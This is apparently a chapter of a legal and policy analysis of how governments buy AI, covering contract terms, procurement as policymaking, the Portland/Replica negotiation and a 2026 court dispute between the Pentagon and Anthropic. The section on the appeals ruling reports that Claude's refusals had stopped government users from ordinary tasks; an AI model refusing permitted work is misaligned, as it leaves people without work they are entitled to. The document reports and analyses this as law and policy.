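The US government's standard clause for buying commercial products has long required sellers to warrant, or promise, that the products are "fit for use for the particular purpose described in this contract". If the county used that wording, its protection would depend heavily on how the contract described the assistant's purpose. An assistant sold for "determining monthly income" fails at its purpose when it misreads back wages. If it were sold for "document processing", the vendor could argue that it had processed the document. The vendor usually has no similar claim against the model's developer, because developers commonly sell access to their models "as is", without promising correct answers.

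The same federal clause protects sellers from paying for consequential damages, the losses that follow indirectly from a defect. The price of a faulty assistant would be a direct loss, but the cost of a claimant's lawsuit would probably be consequential. Software contracts often add a cap, such as one year's fees. Suppose the county pays $120,000 a year and loses a case that costs it $400,000, about what the Idaho claimants' lawyers received in *K.W.* Under that cap, the vendor would owe at most $120,000, and the county's taxpayers would pay at least $280,000. The cap would not change what the county owes the claimant. It also does not bind her, so if she had a good negligence claim against the vendor, she could recover more than $120,000 from it.

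When a contract caps a vendor's liability at the fees paid, an agency that gets the product almost free can recover very little. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing agency, arranged for agencies to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for $1 each. If such a contract also had this kind of cap, the agency could recover only $1. Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, worries mainly that agencies will come to depend on the two companies and lose control of their data.

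An indemnity would help the county more. If the vendor promised to cover third-party claims without a cap, it would pay the whole $400,000, provided it had the money. But the indemnities that developers offer their customers typically cover copyright claims, not wrong answers, so the vendor would bear the cost alone. Vendors sometimes ask customers to indemnify them instead, for claims arising from how the customers use the product. Federal agencies generally cannot agree to that, because they may not promise money that Congress has not appropriated, and many state and local governments face similar limits.

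Logging and audit rights help the claimant more than any term about money. If the contract requires the assistant to record the figure it takes from each document, the county can print that figure in its letters. Model contract clauses written for European public buyers of high-risk AI also require the supplier to help explain individual results to the people affected. An audit right lets the county inspect the vendor's tests and records, but not the developer's unless the developer has accepted the same term.

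The county also needs notice before the model changes. A useful clause would give it time to rerun its test files and let it keep the old version until the new one passes. The vendor can only promise this if the developer keeps the old version running.

Finally, developers attach usage policies that list forbidden or restricted uses, and vendors usually have to pass these policies on to their customers. If the developer's policy required a qualified person to review any decision about benefits, the claimant could not enforce that requirement. The developer could cut off the vendor if it discovered that the county was skipping the review, or cite the policy in court to show that it had forbidden what happened.

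### Buying a system as a way of making policy

In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue that an agency often makes policy when it buys a machine-learning system, but without the process that policy normally requires. Someone must decide what the system should aim for, which errors matter most and how certain it must be before it acts, and these choices replace officials' discretion. When an agency treats the system as an ordinary purchase, the supplier makes most of these choices, with no public participation, no reasoned deliberation and no factual record that a court could review.

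The back wages show how this happens. An office could count back wages in the month they arrive, spread them over the months in which the claimant earned them, or ignore them, and each choice gives different people benefits. If officials had written a rule on the question, they would probably have had to publish it and invite comments. Instead, the vendor's instructions did not cover the question, and the model counted back wages as regular income without anyone in the county deciding that it should. Federal law makes this easier by exempting matters relating to contracts from its general requirement of public comment on rules.

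Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such design choices as policy decisions. An agency would need enough technical expertise to understand the choices, and would have to justify them and disclose them to the public and elected officials. A court could set aside an unjustified choice, as it can other arbitrary decisions. The Arkansas court in *Ledgerwood* required similar disclosure when it stopped a care algorithm because the agency had not told the public enough about it. Mulligan and Bamberger also favour "contestable design", in which the system exposes its important settings so that officials can question and change them during use.

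Public consultation takes time, and ordinary software such as a word processor doesn't need it. The argument covers only systems that make choices of this kind, and an agency could consult on those choices without consulting on the whole purchase. General-purpose models are a harder case because the developer makes most of the design choices before any agency is involved and without considering benefits, so there is no reasoning about back wages to publish. The county could still consult on the choices that mattered most to the claimant, which were the vendor's instructions, the test files and the time that caseworkers get.

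### Three years of emails in Portland

A public body that negotiates carefully can get much better terms than usual. *The Politics of AI Systems are Inextricable from Their Supply Chains* (Gansky, 2025) follows one that did. Gansky used public records requests to obtain more than 1,500 pages of emails from mid-2017 to the end of 2020. Transport planners in the Portland area of Oregon exchanged them with each other and with their vendor, Replica, a startup that began inside Google's parent company. Replica used phone location records and other data to build a simulated population whose journeys would match those of real residents, without revealing where any real person had been.

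The planners declined Replica's standard acceptance test and spent six months negotiating their own. They gave Replica most of their travel surveys and passenger counts to calibrate the model, and held back the rest to check its results. The contract limited how far the simulation could differ from each set of real figures. It also required adequate privacy documentation and "Inability to identify known individuals", and the planners could test the latter by trying to identify people themselves. If the model failed, Replica would have "a reasonable period of time using reasonable commercial efforts" to correct it. After that, either side could end the contract, and Replica would owe a full refund.

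The model failed to meet the agreed criteria. In July 2020 Replica proposed changing them, but the planners refused and began to end the contract. Replica said the planners had supplied too little data for the categories that failed. The planners answered that Replica had apparently not examined the data when it agreed to the criteria, and had raised the problem only after months of work.

In a 2018 email Replica named a few of its data sources, including the location-data companies StreetLight and SafeGraph, but it never told the planners which phone companies' records it used. It cited confidentiality agreements with suppliers and later its own trade secrets, so the planners could not check whether the phone users had consented. A spokesperson did tell a journalist that AT&T was one supplier. Replica also changed its data sources without telling the planners, which invalidated most of the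 agreed tests of whether the model represented different groups fairly. Gansky concludes that public bodies face fundamental limits in making such tools accountable, because a vendor answers to investors and depends on suppliers who insist on secrecy.

This is one project, and emails do not record what people said in meetings or inside Replica. The software also made no decisions about individuals. The outcome looks somewhat better than Gansky's conclusion suggests, since the contract set a clear standard, which the product did not meet, and let the planners leave before they depended on it. The county could copy this method directly by holding back some old files with irregular wages and refusing to accept the assistant until it handled them correctly. Leaving would be harder once caseworkers had used the assistant for years.

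### What most public contracts contain

Few public bodies bargain as the Portland planners did. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI to Ensure Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Use* (2026) analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of their provisions as boilerplate. Only 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These shares are a crude measure, because one well-written audit clause can matter more than many others. But some of the contracts run for a decade or more, so an omission can last for years.

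The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, collected more than 600 state contracts in 2023, with a median value of about $1 million. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of that study, the contract terms matter because an official's decision may come with a hearing or a written record, but when a vendor's system does much of the work, the public has to rely on the purchasing process and whatever the vendor discloses.

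Much AI never goes through a full purchasing process. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, based on interviews with 19 employees in seven cities, found that old purchasing rules largely determine who gets to examine an AI system. A city's reviewers can ask questions during a formal competition, but they may have no chance to when the city makes a small purchase, accepts a free trial or gets a new feature in software it already owns. The study also identified uncooperative vendors as a problem that reforms have yet to address. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* argues that reforms will fall short if they ignore how officials actually buy things. For instance, if the county's vendor had added its assistant to case-management software the county already used, there might have been no new contract to negotiate.

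The Federation of American Scientists recommends that states adopt standard clauses based on a federal framework for managing AI risk, review riskier purchases more closely, as San José and Colorado do, and refuse to award or renew a contract until the vendor has completed a fact sheet about its system. These steps are sensible and inexpensive, though a fact sheet is useful only if somebody can check it. The organisation also discusses cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract that other governments can join. This can spread weak terms to many places at once, but it could also solve the problem Idaho faced when the publisher of its assessment chose to lose the state as a customer rather than show anyone its manual, because a vendor is less likely to give up thirty states than one.

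### Federal purchasing rules

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum usually known as M-25-22, sets the current general rules for how federal agencies buy AI. Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* lists the memorandum's main subjects as monitoring performance, avoiding dependence on one vendor, and intellectual property rights. Vendors may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without the agency's consent, and the memorandum encourages agencies to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features.

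A companion memorandum covers "high-impact" uses, which would include most decisions about benefits. According to the National Law Review, agencies must provide human oversight, offer remedies or appeals to the people affected, and stop using systems that do not meet the minimum requirements. These rules do not bind counties, though they would require much of what the claimant needs if they did. A claimant also cannot normally sue to enforce an OMB memorandum.

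Later federal rules have focused on other concerns. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and to make vendors pay for removing a system if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke those terms. In December OMB told agencies how to write these requirements into contracts. In March 2026 GSA proposed a clause that would let civilian agencies use the AI they buy for any lawful government purpose. The proposal followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the same question.

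### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, in 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for defence work was looser than the commercial one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically because it could not see the defence department's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it.

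In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept a contract term allowing the use of Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he told Anthropic to agree within three days. He said that otherwise the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

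Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Claude was reportedly still running in the Maven targeting system the next day, when missiles hit the school in Minab. On 4 March the department formally notified Anthropic of its designation. That morning Emil Michael, a senior official involved in the designation, emailed the company about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

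The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage, or "otherwise manipulate", information technology to disrupt it, and challenges under it go to the federal appeals court in Washington. A judge in California temporarily blocked the government in late March, Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In April, the Washington court declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law.

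On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition and that the law did not authorise the wider boycott. The department's written justification was a four-page memorandum suggesting that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. The government had since backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that the department could still choose another supplier.

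In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and that refusals had stopped government users more than once. He added that a disagreement over whether the contract permitted Claude's use in a military operation had left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. He found no First Amendment violation, because the department had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. He also held that prompt notice and a chance to object afterwards satisfied due process.

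The wording of the two statutes explains some of the difference, since one refers to a "person" and the other to an "adversary", a term that hardly fits Anthropic. The judges also understood the same events differently. One of the refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Lin found that Anthropic had promptly worked with the agency to fix the problem. The disagreement over the operation began with an Anthropic executive's remark to another supplier, and no one disputed that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department he had no objection to that use.

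Lin's findings seem more persuasive on the facts, because an official who fears sabotage does not usually keep negotiating with the suspected saboteur. The appeals court's concern about reliability is real but applies to every language model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing. The majority has a better point about contract terms, since a vendor's refusal to accept an essential term is an ordinary reason not to buy from it. It is less clear why the refusal should also stop other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

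For now the exclusion under the 2018 law stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the case was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products. A vendor that built its product on Claude may therefore have to replace the model because of a dispute it had no part in.

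### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's central argument is that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, while nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael also raised a practical worry, saying that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander would understandably not want to depend on that call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank allied with the president, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it can keep control over lawful military uses of technology the military depends on.

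Amodei said publicly that military decisions belong to the department, and Anthropic did not claim a right to make them. He argued that some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely. In an email to Michael, he wrote that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". Anthropic thought that Claude could not reliably select and attack targets without a human, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

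The limit on autonomous weapons resembles a manufacturer's warning about how much a crane can lift, and the developer is well placed to give it. The department could test the claim and decide to take the risk, but it should have to do so knowingly. The limit on surveillance is mainly a view about what the law should forbid. A developer has the right not to sell, but it has no special authority on that question, and Congress would be the proper body to answer it.

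Even so, "all lawful uses" favors the government, because its own lawyers first decide what is lawful, often in secret, and the people it watches may never learn enough to challenge them. A developer's limits are one of the few outside checks that apply before harm occurs, but a department with several suppliers can buy from whichever imposes the fewest. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors that had never raised its concerns.

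Mulligan and Bamberger's complaint applies to both sides. An under-secretary and a chief executive negotiated limits on AI surveillance of Americans by emailing each other drafts. The public learned the details because the negotiation failed and the dispute went to court. If the negotiation had succeeded, the agreed limits would have become policy, and few people would have known what they were.

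The appeals court's ruling may also make such limits rarer. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association of technology companies, argues that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's similar argument that American businesses could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Both CCIA and Anthropic have an interest in the outcome, but a supplier that tells the government what its product should not do does now risk more than losing the sale.

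### Does a limit make the developer responsible?

A developer that restricts how people use its model shows that it foresaw a danger and wanted some control over it, and knowledge and control are two of the usual grounds for responsibility. Similarly, under American tort law, a company can be liable if it keeps control over part of a contractor's work and uses that control carelessly, or if it undertakes to protect other people and does it badly. If the county's developer scanned for forbidden uses, saw thousands of queries that ended in stopped benefits and did nothing, it could hardly claim that it didn't know.

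But a developer can set written limits on use without controlling how its system is used. Anthropic could neither see what the department asked Claude to do nor intervene. If writing a usage policy were enough to create liability, cautious developers would write none and monitor nothing, which would leave claimants worse off. It would be no better to let a policy reduce a developer's obligations just because it exists. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that clearly forbids high-risk uses can escape the duty to help a customer that ignores the ban, even if the developer does not enforce it.

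It would be fairer to judge the developer by what it did about its own limit on use. A ban on using the model for benefits decisions should not protect a developer whose sales staff pitch it to benefits vendors. But if the developer plainly warned a vendor, with supporting test results, that the model misreads irregular income, and the vendor ignored the warning, much of the responsibility moves to the vendor.

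Suppose the Pentagon read Amodei's emails, then had Claude choose and attack targets on its own, and Claude killed the wrong people. The emails would show that Anthropic knew the model was unreliable for that purpose, but also that it had warned the customer, which is one of the conditions of the contractor defence in *Boyle*. The department would have known the risk when it made the decision, but the victims would probably gain nothing from that because of the government's immunity.
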